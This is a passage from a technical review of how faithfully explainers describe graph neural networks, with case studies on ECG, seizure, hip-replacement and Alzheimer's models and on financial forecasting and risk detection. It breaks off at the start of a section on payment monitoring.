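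This is good evidence against using these attention weights as a map of the plant. It doesn't directly refute Deng and Hooi, because the study tested a different network, MTAD-GAT, which reconstructs readings instead of forecasting them. Its version of MTAD-GAT also used GATv2, a newer form of attention in which two sensors can rank the same neighbours differently, and this should have made the right pairs easier to find.

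The result also does not show that the weights misrepresent the model. The network only had to reconstruct its input, and it could use any statistically useful variable to do so, whether or not that variable was physically connected. An engineer who relied on the weights to trace a fault through the pipes would go wrong even if the weights described the computation perfectly.

### Explanations known to be false

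With self-explaining networks, researchers can build the opposite kind of test, in which the explanation is certain to be wrong. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, study such networks for static graphs. In these networks, an extractor reads the whole graph and selects a piece of it as the explanation, and a classifier predicts from that piece.

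Their simplest example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node in every graph. The class depends on whether the blue nodes outnumber the red ones. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The classifier only needs to check the colour of the selected node. Every prediction is correct, but the explanations are useless because every graph contains both the green and violet nodes, whatever its class.

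The researchers proved that five common designs can reach the lowest possible loss in this way, so a low loss does not rule it out. They also found such explanations after ordinary training. One network recognized handwritten digits with 87% accuracy while highlighting background pixels. Another, which the researchers had limited to small explanations, judged the sentiment of sentences with 82.5% accuracy while highlighting punctuation and common words such as "the". A developer can also plant such explanations deliberately. The researchers used networks with planted explanations to test faithfulness metrics, because they knew those explanations were false.

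They report a *rejection ratio*, the share of explanations that a metric flags as unfaithful. A sufficiency metric flags an explanation if the predicted class changes for at least one altered graph that still contains it. A necessity metric, such as fidelity-plus, flags it if the class stays the same after an alteration to the explanation itself. Each metric uses up to 50 alterations per graph. Since all the explanations are false, the ideal ratio is 100%. The table gives the range over three network designs.

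| Metric | Coloured nodes | Digits | MUTAG molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity-plus | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% |
| Fidelity-minus | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% |
| Robust fidelity-minus | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% |
| Swapping the rest of the graph | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% |

On MUTAG, where the task is to predict whether a molecule causes mutations, about 95% of the false explanations passed the fidelity-plus test. The classifier gets its information only through the atoms that the extractor selects, so deleting those atoms tends to change the prediction even though the evidence is elsewhere in the molecule.

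The coloured graphs show how the sufficiency metrics fail. Suppose a graph has six red and four blue nodes, and the network selects the green node. Fidelity-minus keeps only the green node. With no red or blue nodes left, blue doesn't outnumber red, so the extractor selects green again and the class stays the same. The robust version deletes edges at random, which can't change the number of nodes of each colour, so the false explanation passes both tests.

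Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and is itself part of the original graph G:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( prediction for G, prediction for G′ )

Here d measures the distance between predictions. In the example, EST can keep the green node, the violet node and all four blue nodes but drop three of the red ones. Blue nodes then outnumber red ones by four to three, so the extractor selects the violet node and the class changes. In practice, the test tries a random sample of these graphs, and rejections rise to about 65% with a larger sample.

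EST's main advantage is that it never failed completely. On the molecules, replacing the rest of the graph with part of another graph rejected even more of the false explanations than EST did. On the coloured graphs and the sentences, EST did far better than this replacement method but still accepted roughly half of the false explanations.

A test that rejected every explanation would score 100% here, so it also matters how often EST rejects good ones. One of the ordinarily trained digit networks mostly highlighted the digit itself, and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. EST can still reject a faithful explanation, because one altered graph that confuses the model is enough for a rejection. It also cannot detect when an explanation is padded with unnecessary input. One of the sentence networks returned the entire sentence every time, and EST rejected none of its explanations.

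Post-hoc explainers can't fail in this way, because their output plays no part in the prediction and so can't pass the answer to a classifier. But researchers judge post-hoc explanations with the same metrics, so the weakness of those metrics still matters. For example, if a seizure detector outputs "normal" for an empty graph, it would probably also output "normal" when given only one pair of electrodes from a normal recording. Almost any pair would then get a perfect fidelity-minus.

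### Comparisons with chance

A random control shows how much of a result an arbitrary choice would also have produced. *How Much Graph Is Too Much?* (Maru, Han and Mamidala, 2026) applies such controls to the graph itself. The researchers forecast unemployment in US states, with edges between states that share a border; traffic speeds in Los Angeles, with edges between nearby roads; and electricity demand, with edges for links in the power grid. They then retrained the same network on other graphs. In one, they kept each node's number of neighbours but chose the neighbours at random, and in another, they rewired every edge.

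The errors below are averages over three training runs, as percentages of the total observed values.

| Graph | Unemployment | Traffic | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.63 | 7.74 | 6.18 |
| Domain knowledge | 1.36 | 7.64 | 5.27 |
| Random neighbours | 1.27 | 7.81 | 5.31 |
| All edges rewired | 1.26 | 7.56 | 5.36 |
| Residual correlations | 1.23 | 6.87 | 5.00 |

Maru and colleagues conclude that random graphs perform about as well as the domain graph on unemployment. Judging by their figures, random graphs do nearly as well in all three domains. On electricity, random neighbours produced about 95% of the domain graph's improvement over no graph. One likely reason is that averaging any few series helps to estimate their shared movement, and a single common component explains 93% of the variation in unemployment.

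The choice of neighbours can matter, though. The graph in the last row links series whose changes remain correlated after subtracting the average change across all series, and it was clearly the best on traffic.

An explainer could faithfully report that the forecast for Ohio depended on the edge from Indiana, and an economist would find this convincing because the two states share a border. If a network with random edges forecasts just as well, the dependence is real but is weak evidence about the labour market. Running the explainer on the network with rewired edges too would be a useful control. If an expert finds those explanations equally reasonable, plausibility is very weak evidence that an explanation reflects the labour market.

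In *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the saliency explainer with random edge selection on eight models and eight static graphs. They use saliency to pick the top 10% of the edges within two steps of a node, compute the characterization score, and subtract the score of the same number of random edges. The difference is measured on a 100-point scale, and zero means that saliency did no better than random selection.

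Saliency's average lead was 31 points for GFT, 27 for GraphSAGE and 24 for GIT, but at most 14 for the other five models. Results on single graphs varied more. For example, saliency led by 52 points for GraphSAGE on a graph of Wikipedia articles but by only 1 point for GraphMAE on a graph of crowdworkers. An explainer that works well on one network may therefore not work well on another, so anyone who relies on saliency should repeat the comparison on their own model, which needs only gradients and a few extra runs.

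*Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) proposes a similar control for time steps in a recurrent graph network that detects anomalous edges. It compares the effect of altering the time step the explainer identified with that of altering a random one. It also tests explanations beyond the detector's most confident correct alarms, which are likely to be the easiest cases.

However, a randomly chosen time step is a weak baseline for explaining many forecasting models. If a model relies mostly on the latest reading, a rule that always names the last step will easily beat a random choice without examining the model. An explainer of forecasts should also beat that rule.

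### Benchmark frameworks from 2026

Two frameworks from 2026 combine several of these tests, both for static graphs. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reject planted answers because a model may have learned something else. Their framework, developed largely at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, compares explainers with random rankings and covers numerical predictions as well as classes. Its four measures are:

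- *Pertinence*: whether deleting edges in the explainer's order lowers the output faster than deleting them in a random order.
- *Effective compactness*: how many deletions it takes to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100.
- *Stability*: whether repeated runs give the same scores.
- *Time*: how long an explanation takes.

Pertinence is

p = (1/K) × number of steps k at which C(k) < R(k)

where C(k) is the output after deleting the explainer's top k edges, R(k) is the output after k random deletions, and K is the number of deletions tested. The framework averages p over many random orders. A random ranking should score about 0.5. The researchers ran eight explainers on ten tasks, about two million explanations in all. These are the results for edges with five of the explainers:

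| Explainer | Node classes | Node values | Edge classes | Edge values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Input × gradient | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer's edge rankings were hardly better than random ones. Scores below 0.5 don't prove that a ranking is worse than random, because the formula counts ties as failures, including cases where neither the explainer's deletions nor the random ones change the output.

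The gap between saliency and input × gradient probably comes from the sign of the gradient. If every edge has a weight of 1, multiplying the gradient by the input changes nothing, so the two methods differ only in that saliency discards the sign. Pertinence increases only when the output falls, so it favours explainers that distinguish edges that raise the output from those that lower it. Jang and colleagues found the same bias in tests on time series.

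Nerini and colleagues recommend input × gradient for most tasks and advise against GraphMask, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported good results with it. Schlichtkrull and colleagues also found that GraphMask did much worse when they optimized it separately for each example. It took 3 to 12 seconds per explanation in Nerini and colleagues' benchmark, which suggests that they may have used this weaker form.

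An explainer can get a high stability score even if its ranking of edges changes from run to run, because the framework measures the distance between the lists of scores instead of comparing their order. If one run scores three edges 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and the next scores them 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, the ranking has reversed, but stability is still 0.98. GNNExplainer scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for edges, although Di Mauro and colleagues found that its rankings often changed. A user who looks only at the top few edges could see a different explanation each time.

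The framework's software is proprietary, but the paper includes pseudocode, and the researchers offer access to selected snippets of the code on request.

The other framework, AIM, by Proszewska and Siddharth, does compare explanations with planted answers where they exist, using two of its ten measures. Another five test single explanations for sufficiency, necessity, consistency between runs, and robustness to small changes in nodes or edges. The last three apply to self-explaining networks that learn a set of typical patterns and classify a graph by its similarity to them. AIM does not measure the size of an explanation, on the grounds that a short one may omit something important.

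Two of those last three measures alter the learned patterns and check whether the explanations of individual predictions change. The explanations often changed very little, which suggests that the networks used their patterns less than their design implies. Consistency between runs was also low for all the self-explaining networks of this type, especially on real data.

The two frameworks partly agree about post-hoc explainers. Integrated Gradients clearly beat GNNExplainer on AIM's planted shapes, as it did on pertinence, but the two explainers tied at 0.77 on molecules. GNNExplainer had ranked higher under GInX-Eval, perhaps partly because GInX-Eval tests retrained models, while pertinence is based on the original model's output.

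## Case studies in medicine

Medical recordings rarely come with a known correct explanation, but cardiologists and neurologists know which leads or electrodes should show evidence of a diagnosis. Most medical studies therefore compare the explainer's output with that knowledge. This comparison measures plausibility, and few medical studies also test faithfulness by altering the input or the model.

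### Locating heart attacks on an ECG

A standard ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different angle. The leads that change therefore indicate which part of the heart muscle an infarction (heart attack) has damaged. An inferior infarction usually shows in leads II, III and aVF, and an anteroseptal one in V1 to V4. *xGNN4MI* (Maurer, Hempel and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that turns ECGs into graphs, classifies them and explains the results.

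The software cuts each 10-second recording into 25 patches of 400 milliseconds and creates one node for each lead in each patch. This gives 300 nodes with 100 readings each. Within a patch, edges join the six limb leads to one another and the six chest leads to one another, and links among I, aVF, V4 and V5 connect the two groups. Further edges join consecutive patches of the same lead. The graph is the same for every patient. A graph convolutional network passes messages over it five times, and a final layer predicts a diagnosis from all the node states.

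Maurer and colleagues trained the network on PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, using only the 15,895 recordings whose labels a person had validated. In the first task, the network sorted recordings into five broad classes, such as normal, infarction and hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle). It classified 69% of the test recordings correctly, but labelled 121 of 544 infarctions as normal. For the second task, the researchers trained the same architecture to distinguish anteroseptal infarctions, inferior infarctions and healthy hearts, which it did with 78% accuracy.

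They then tried the second model on 673 recordings from SHIP, a population study in north-eastern Germany. It found 94% of the inferior infarctions but recognized only 32% of the healthy people as healthy. (The paper also gives this figure as 24%, but only 32% fits its total of 425 correct classifications.)

Maurer and colleagues used GNNExplainer to score the nodes and edges of every correctly classified recording, then averaged the scores within each class. The averages ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5. For anteroseptal infarctions, leads V1, V2 and V3 scored above 0.4. For inferior infarctions, leads III and aVR scored highest, and the links among the limb leads also scored well. Scores for healthy hearts were spread fairly evenly. The researchers conclude that the network relies on physiologically meaningful features.

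This conclusion is based on the average maps, which agree with cardiology textbooks and look similar in both cohorts. The paper reports no test that removes the highlighted leads, compares them with random ones or applies the explainer to an untrained network. It also doesn't report how much the scores vary between runs, although Di Mauro and colleagues found that GNNExplainer's rankings often changed. Averaging over hundreds of recordings smooths out such variation, but a cardiologist would look at one patient's map.

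Three of the paper's results are reasons for caution. The first is the high score of aVR, which is not a textbook lead for inferior infarction. Maurer and colleagues point to research linking aVR to cardiogenic shock, a severe complication. A simpler explanation is that the network could be using aVR as a substitute for lead II, because aVR is calculated from leads I and II as −(I + II)/2. The six limb leads contain only two independent signals, so the ranking among them may mean little.

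The results for the first task's model are a second reason for doubt. The explainer scored leads III and aVR highest for both inferior and anteroseptal infarctions, which is plausible only for the inferior type. This map may still be faithful, since the model only had to detect an infarction, not locate it. Without a removal test, we can't tell whether the implausible map describes its model less faithfully than the plausible one does.

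The third result is that the maps for SHIP resembled the earlier ones even though the network misclassified about 160 of the 239 healthy people. The maps cover only correct classifications, so they can't explain these false alarms. The QRS complex, the part of the signal produced when the heart's main chambers activate, lasted longer in SHIP, which may have caused the errors. Maurer and colleagues acknowledge that the maps alone don't guarantee that a model will work on new patients.

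A basic faithfulness test would be easy to run. Researchers could flatten leads V1 to V3 in recordings that the network labels anteroseptal, flatten V4 to V6 in a second copy, and compare how far the predicted probability falls. They could also run the test on individual patients.

### Predicting hip replacements from health records

*Explainable temporal graph-based CNNs for predicting hip replacement risk using EHR data* (Hancox, Wong and colleagues, 2026) explains a model that estimates whether a patient will need a hip replacement within five years. The model uses the codes that British general practices enter for diagnoses, prescriptions and other events. The cohort contained 5,243 patients who had a hip replacement and 5,243 who did not. The paper does not report the model's accuracy.

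Each patient's record becomes a graph with clinical codes as nodes and the time between visits on the edges. The model stores this graph as a three-dimensional array (code × code × visit). It slides filters along the visit dimension, and later layers convert the filters' responses into a predicted risk. The model is a convolutional network applied to a graph and does not use message passing.

The researchers compared four post-hoc explainers:

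- *Grad-CAM* scores the visits that raised the risk.
- *Grad-CAM (abs)* uses absolute values, so it also includes visits that lowered the risk but does not show the direction.
- *Fm-act* scores visits by how strongly the filters respond to them.
- *Edge-act* multiplies the filters by the patient's record to score the links between codes.

The formulas for fm-act and edge-act leave out the layers after the filters. If those layers turned a strong filter response into a lower predicted risk instead of a higher one, neither map would change. The two methods therefore show what the filters detect, which is only part of how the model reaches its prediction.

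Hancox and colleagues tested how the heat maps depend on the model by adding random noise to the trained weights and measuring the average change in the maps. They reasoned that a map that stays the same can't reflect what the model learned. The change was 15.89 for one version of edge-act, 4.40 for Grad-CAM and 0.03 for one version of fm-act. The test is a useful minimum requirement, and that version of fm-act almost fails it. Edge-act passes easily, but it could hardly fail, because its scores are computed from the weights that the test alters. A second test changed clinical codes in the record and measured the change in the map, but not in the predicted risk.

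The researchers state that the methods can't be falsified without human interpretation. That seems too pessimistic, because anyone with access to the model could delete a highlighted visit, recalculate the risk and compare the change with the effect of deleting another visit.

Seven clinicians each chose the easiest map to interpret for five patients, giving 35 votes in total. Fm-act received the most votes, with 15, and Grad-CAM (abs) came last with one. Fm-act was also the method that the researchers found most prone to false saliency, meaning maps that barely depend on the model's weights. Six of the seven clinicians said that the graphs helped them understand the model's decisions at least slightly, but only two found them useful for clinical decisions. Satisfaction was lower for longer records, and the clinicians' feedback suggested that the display was too crowded for a general practice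 appointment.

To look for patterns across patients, the researchers collected connected groups of codes that edge-act highlighted. Of 13,383 such groups, 79% occurred only once. The most common group among high-risk patients was a non-opioid painkiller followed by an anti-inflammatory drug. People with painful hips take painkillers, so this pattern makes sense, but it doesn't mean that the drugs damage hips or that changing a prescription would prevent surgery. Hancox and colleagues warn that the highlighted features may not be causal, yet they also suggest that the tool could inform decisions about prescribing painkillers.

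### Seizures and directed links between electrodes

*Directed graph neural networks with partial directed coherence for seizure prediction* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of an explainer among the medical studies here. The model distinguishes five-second EEG segments recorded 10 to 15 minutes before a seizure from segments recorded more than two hours from any seizure. Each segment becomes one graph, in which a directed edge from one electrode to another measures how much the first electrode's past signal helps predict the second's. The network classifies this graph, so the order of events within the segment affects the result only through the edge weights and node features.

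The main cohort consisted of 68 patients who had no disabling seizures for at least a year after surgery. Their doctors had therefore probably identified the right brain region, which makes that region an unusually good clinical reference. The model's accuracy was 97.7% when its training data included other seizures from the same patients, and 82.8% for patients who were not in the training data.

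The researchers deleted the edges that GNNExplainer ranked highest, from 10% to 80% of the total, and measured accuracy and the predicted probability. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only those edges. GNNExplainer did better than Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and random selection at every level in both tests, which is evidence that the edges it ranked highest mattered to the model. This order of explainers is the reverse of what Nerini and colleagues found on static graphs.

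In this test, the network's output may change partly because deleting edges leaves an unusually sparse graph. The graphs had about 554 edges on average before a seizure and 581 at other times, so deleting 10% of the edges removes about 57, twice the difference between the classes. Random deletion controls for the number of edges but not for their strength. Deleting the strongest edges without using an explainer would be a useful extra control.

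That control matters because of how Zhao and colleagues calculate their final scores:

edge importance = mask value × original edge weight

Suppose one edge has a weight of 0.8 and a mask value of 0.5, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a mask value of 0.9. Multiplying weight by mask value gives scores of 0.40 and 0.27, so the stronger edge ranks first even though the explainer gave the weaker one a higher mask value. If every mask value were the same, the explanation would just list the strongest connections, much like the plots of Kotoge and colleagues, who used no post-hoc explainer.

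Electrodes near the seizure-generating region received stronger incoming connections, both in the full graphs and in the explanations. Because the scores include the original weights, some of that agreement would appear even if the mask contained no information about the model, which weakens the paper's clinical comparison.

Zhao and colleagues also report that each of eight measures of network structure changed in the same direction before a seizure in the explanations as in the full graphs. But they kept the top 30% of edges because this was the smallest share at which all eight measures agreed. At smaller shares, three of them reversed. The agreement therefore results from that choice and isn't separate evidence for the explanations.

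*Physics-informed graph neural networks for robust cross-patient epileptic seizure prediction* (Amiri, Nedaei and Makkiabadi, 2026) presents a network that predicts seizures up to 90 minutes ahead, using edges that can join more than two electrodes. Three epilepsy specialists reviewed GNNExplainer's maps for 20 seizures and rated the plausibility of the highlighted electrodes at 4.2 out of 5 on average. Agreement between the maps and the specialists' own choice of electrodes was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The specialists rated their trust in the predictions at 4.3 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for a recurrent network without explanations. The results include no test of how altering the highlighted electrodes affects the predictions.

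### Brain imaging and Alzheimer's disease

*Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis* (Ali, Piana and colleagues, 2025) reviews 73 studies, most of which use static graphs. The explanation methods it describes include Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, attention weights and the scores that some networks use to select nodes. Outside Alzheimer's diagnosis, *HKD-MGIN* uses GNNExplainer to find the brain connections that predict an adolescent's age.

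The meaning of an explanation depends on what the graph's nodes and edges represent. In some studies, each node is a brain region and each edge is a connection between regions, so an explainer can highlight a region such as the hippocampus. In others, each node is a patient, and edges join patients with similar scans, ages or other characteristics. An important edge then identifies another patient whose data influenced the diagnosis, and a doctor may find this much harder to interpret or discuss than a brain region.

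Researchers usually validate these explanations by relating the highlighted regions to known anatomy, which is a permissive standard. Ali and colleagues describe one study in which Grad-CAM highlighted the putamen and pallidum, and another in which it highlighted the hippocampus and temporal pole. Both sets of regions count as findings about Alzheimer's disease. The studies used different scans and models, so both explanations may be faithful, but a match with known anatomy isn't enough to show that they are.

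Two of the reviewed studies removed parts of the brain graph. One left out a single region at a time and recorded the change in accuracy, and the other removed nodes. Both used removal to produce the explanation, not to check the output of a separate explainer.

The review also covers a 2021 spatiotemporal model by Kim and colleagues. It combines a graph network with a recurrent layer to analyse repeated MRI scans, and GNNExplainer identifies the important nodes and features. Ali and colleagues list its accuracy at distinguishing mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's disease as 53.5%. The dataset had 312 people with mild impairment and 228 with Alzheimer's, so a model that always predicted mild impairment would be right 58% of the time. If the test set had a similar mix, even a perfectly faithful explanation would describe a model that had learned little about how the two conditions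 differ.

| Study | Prediction | Unit explained | Explainer | Faithfulness test | Clinicians' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurer and colleagues | Heart disease and site of infarction | Leads and their links | GNNExplainer | None reported | No ratings; comparison with textbook criteria |
| Hancox and colleagues | Hip replacement within five years | Visits, or links between codes | Grad-CAM (two versions), fm-act, edge-act | Partial: noise in the weights and altered codes, but no effect on risk measured | Seven assessed the maps |
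| Zhao and colleagues | Seizure in 10 to 15 minutes | Directed links between electrodes | GNNExplainer, multiplied by edge weight | Yes: deleting or keeping the top edges | Doctors located the seizure region; no ratings |
| Amiri and colleagues | Seizure within 90 minutes | Electrodes | GNNExplainer | None in the results | Three rated the maps |
| Kim and colleagues, as reviewed by Ali and colleagues | Mild impairment or Alzheimer's | Graph nodes and features | GNNExplainer | None mentioned | None mentioned |

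### Why a plausible map is not enough

Amiri and colleagues infer from the specialists' agreement that their model learned clinically meaningful patterns "rather than artifacts", but the agreement doesn't rule out artefacts from eye movements. The highest-scoring channel, FP1–F7, records the difference between two electrodes at the front of the head, where eye movements produce strong signals. The researchers' cleaning procedure treated a concentration of signal at Fp1 and Fp2 as a sign of an eye artefact. If some of that artefact survived the cleaning and the model used it, the map could look much the same.

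The maps pointed to the correct brain region in 18 of 22 patients (82%). But about 71% of the cohort had temporal lobe epilepsy, so a map that highlighted the temporal electrodes for everyone would have been right nearly as often.

The same problem can arise with an ECG. Suppose the ward treating most anteroseptal infarctions has a machine that adds a faint electrical hum to V1, V2 and V3. A network could learn to detect the hum instead of the infarction. Maurer and colleagues applied no filtering beyond resampling to 250 readings per second, which is fast enough to preserve a 50-hertz hum from the power supply. An explainer that scores whole leads would highlight V1 to V3 whether the network had learned to detect the hum or the infarction, because both appear in those leads.

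Deleting the three leads wouldn't settle the matter, since both networks would lose what they use. The map could therefore pass a removal test and be faithful at the level of leads, while the cardiologist's conclusion about what the network had learned was still wrong. The researchers need to alter the hum and the infarct pattern separately. With invented probabilities of an anteroseptal infarction, the results might be:

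| Contents of V1 to V3 | Network that uses the infarct pattern | Network that uses the hum |
|---|---|---|
| Infarct pattern and hum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Infarct pattern only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Hum only | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the hum appears in every infarction recording in the hospital's data and in no healthy one, only the cases in the first and last rows occur, and the two networks are indistinguishable. Their predictions differ in the middle two cases, which researchers can create by filtering the hum out of infarction recordings (second row) or adding it to healthy ones (third row).

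This requires knowing which artefact to look for. If the artefact is unknown, recordings from other hospitals and machines can show that something is wrong, but not what it is. The poor results for healthy people in SHIP are such a warning, but a real difference between the populations could explain them as easily as an artefact could.

Researchers can also test the explainer by training one network on clean recordings and another on recordings with a planted hum. If the maps for the two networks look alike, researchers cannot use such maps to rule out an artefact. Maps with finer time resolution might distinguish the networks better, because hum runs through the whole recording, whereas the changes that indicate an infarction occupy a small part of each heartbeat. Patches of 400 milliseconds, about half a heartbeat at rest, are probably too coarse to show this difference.

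A second control is to train a network on shuffled diagnoses, so it can't learn a real link between the ECG and the disease. If the average map for anteroseptal recordings still highlights V1 to V3, the map reflects the shape of the signals rather than what the network learned from the diagnoses.

Plausible maps may be useful even without faithfulness tests, because they can help people find gross errors and form hypotheses. A map that highlights a disconnected electrode gives an engineer a reason to investigate. Sussek and Heindorf found a fault in an event model's code by following up a surprising explanation. In the hip-replacement study, one clinician questioned why high blood pressure should affect the prediction, and developers ought to hear such questions.

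An explainer's faithfulness matters even less when it is used to generate hypotheses, because researchers will test them on new data. Zhao and colleagues propose using electrodes inside the skull to test their finding about incoming connections. That experiment would be informative even if GNNExplainer's explanation of the model were wrong.

But finding errors this way works only if the explainer reveals them. If the mask is multiplied by the edge weight, for example, strong connections that a neurologist expects to see can hide the model's reliance on a weak, meaningless one. An implausible map is a good reason to examine both the model and the explainer, but faithfulness tests are still needed when the map looks plausible.

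## Case studies in finance

Financial analysts have no fixed reference for how markets, companies or bank accounts affect one another, whereas a cardiologist can compare an explanation with anatomy, which stays the same. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Review on Graph Neural Network Methods in Financial Applications*, found little research on explaining graph networks in finance. More has appeared since, mainly on market and company forecasts and on payment monitoring.

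### Learned links between stock markets

In *Stock Market Telepathy*, Bursa (2025) forecast the main stock indices of the G7 countries and the four MINT countries (Mexico, Indonesia, Nigeria and Türkiye). The study used MTGNN, a model by Wu and colleagues that learns its adjacency matrix during training. Bursa trained it on the first 60% of the data, which ran from 2012 to 2024.

Bursa measured influence by summing the columns of the learned matrix, not with a post-hoc explainer. The United States and Indonesia had seven direct links each, Türkiye had six, and Germany and Canada had five each. When routes of up to two links were counted, the United States had 39, Canada 34, Indonesia 31 and Türkiye 25. The paper names these four as the most influential markets in their groups. Germany tied with Canada on direct links, so its absence from the list depends on whether two-link routes are counted.

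Bursa states explicitly that the graph is only the one that minimized the forecast error and is not causal. The conclusion still suggests following these four markets for insight into the others.

The column totals are weak evidence even about the model. The paper defines the entry in row i and column j as a link from i to j, so a column total counts a market's incoming links, and the "most influential" markets would be the ones that receive the most information. The code may use the opposite convention, but this is unclear from the text. The totals also don't measure how much each link changes the forecasts. A better test would delete Indonesia's outgoing links and measure the change in the other ten forecasts.

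The links may also depend on the random seed used in training. *GARLIC* (2026), which learns a graph from intensive-care data, found different links with different seeds. It interprets this to mean that several graphs can work equally well, and it averages the matrices from five runs. Bursa shows a single graph, so we can't tell whether Indonesia would keep its place after retraining.

### Links that change

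Links computed from market data can change quickly. Wade (2026), in *Do Better Volatility Forecasts Lead to Better Portfolios?*, forecast the weekly volatility of 465 large US stocks. One version of the network recomputes its links every week, joining two stocks if the correlation between their recent returns is at least 0.3 in absolute value. Each stock then receives the unweighted mean of its neighbours' states, so each neighbour's weight depends on how many neighbours the stock has.

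| Week beginning | Pairs linked | Average neighbours per stock | Weight of one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January 2018 | 9.2% | 43 | 2.4% |
| 23 March 2020 | 93.3% | 433 | 0.2% |
| 9 December 2024 | 17.4% | 81 | 1.2% |

In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, the network was close to averaging the whole market. An explainer that listed a stock's five most important neighbours would have described this computation poorly, even if it had ranked them correctly.

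Wade also tested a fixed graph with 13,886 directed links, derived from Granger causality tests on the training period, 2015 to 2022. On data from 2024 and 2025, the model using this graph had a mean squared error of 0.0337, compared with 0.0322 for the weekly correlation graph and 0.0324 for a recurrent network with no graph. These results fit the idea that old links make predictions worse, but the differences are small, and the two graphs also represent different kinds of relation. Adding market-wide indicators lowered the Granger version's error to 0.0314.

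Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When GNNs Fail*, propose a measure of how fast such links change, called Temporal Correlation Volatility:

TCV = (1 / (2N(T − 1))) × Σₜ ‖Âₜ − Âₜ₋₁‖

Here Âₜ is the matrix of correlations among the N series in a short window around step t, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The measure is close to 0 when the correlations barely change from one step to the next.

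The researchers generated artificial series from a graph that either stayed the same or kept switching. Four graph networks, including MTGNN, had errors 16% to 27% higher on the switching data. However, the error of a simple network with no graph also rose 15%, so much of the increase may have occurred because the switching data was harder to predict, rather than because the graph networks used outdated links. The simple network had the highest error of the seven models in both settings.

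There is less evidence for finance. Shao and colleagues mention economic shocks as a reason for their work, but their only financial dataset, which covers exchange rates, has a TCV of 0.007. The most volatile real datasets cover energy, and the German one has a TCV of 0.997.

A low TCV doesn't guarantee that an old graph is still right, because the measure compares only neighbouring steps. For example, if the correlation between two currencies falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.1 over 800 days, it changes by 0.001 a day, which gives a TCV of about 0.0004. But a graph fitted at the start would be badly wrong by the end.

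An explanation can be faithful to the model and still describe a relation that no longer holds. Suppose the four-series forecaster was trained when the price of stock B tended to move before that of stock A, because B's company supplied A's. The supply contract has since ended, but the network still uses B's message, which contributes 1 to the forecast of 2.5 for A. An explainer that gives B a score of 1 describes the model correctly, and a removal test will confirm the score. If A's next value is 1.5, B's message accounts for the whole error. An analyst who took the explanation as evidence that B still drives A would be wrong.

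Fidelity scores can't show whether the edge from B still makes the forecasts more accurate, because they compare one output of the model with another. A simple extra check would be to rerun the past few months' forecasts without that edge and compare them with what actually happened. If the errors shrink, the edge still influences the forecasts but no longer improves them.

### Post-hoc explainers on company graphs

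Du, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Evidence Subgraphs for Financial Risk Detection*, ran post-hoc explainers on three financial graphs. One connects 185 listed companies through investments, supply chains, partnerships and shared industries, and includes 275 of their executives. The other two cover smaller firms, some of which went bankrupt. The explanations consist of links and node features, but not time steps.

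Du and colleagues' explainer, CF³, trains a generator to select links and features that are enough to preserve the prediction and whose removal changes it. They argue that an explainer that checks only whether the selection preserves the prediction may include irrelevant links, while a purely counterfactual one, which checks only whether removal changes the prediction, may find a small part of the risk and miss the rest.

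They also asked three senior financial experts to pick the main sources of risk. These are some of the results for the listed companies:

| Explainer | Predictions that change without the explanation | Predictions that change with only the explanation | Top risk source matches an expert's pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF³ | 47% | 11% | 84% |
| GNNExplainer | 40% | 18% | 82% |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 25% | 19% | 77% |
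| FinGPT | Not tested | Not tested | 82% |

The last row shows that agreement with the experts is weak evidence of faithfulness. FinGPT, a language model, received information about each company's relations and explained its own prediction rather than the graph network's, yet it matched the experts as often as GNNExplainer did. The standard is also lenient, since an explainer only has to match one of three experts.

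The removal results are better evidence that CF³ found links and features the model uses. But the model was right for only 61% of the listed companies, so even a perfect explanation would often be of a wrong prediction.

CF-GNNExplainer did much worse on a graph of small firms. It searches for links whose deletion changes the prediction, but deleting the links it selected changed only 2.6% of one bankruptcy model's predictions. One possible reason is that a firm's own record of lawsuits and credit problems was enough to keep the prediction the same whichever links were removed. CF-GNNExplainer cannot show this because it can only delete links.

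In a case study, CF³ highlighted a firm's poor credit history, its lawsuits and its two bankrupt subsidiaries. Du and colleagues infer that a company which operates normally and avoids debt lawsuits will not be at risk of bankruptcy. This treats an explanation of the model's prediction as an explanation of bankruptcy itself. Creditors sue because a company hasn't paid them, so preventing the lawsuit would leave the debt unpaid.

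### An agreement score that measures almost nothing

In payment monitoring, explanations may have to be fast as well as faithful. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system that screens instant euro payments for money laundering. These payments must settle within ten seconds, and Abolfadl set a limit of 200 milliseconds for the score, explanation and decision together.

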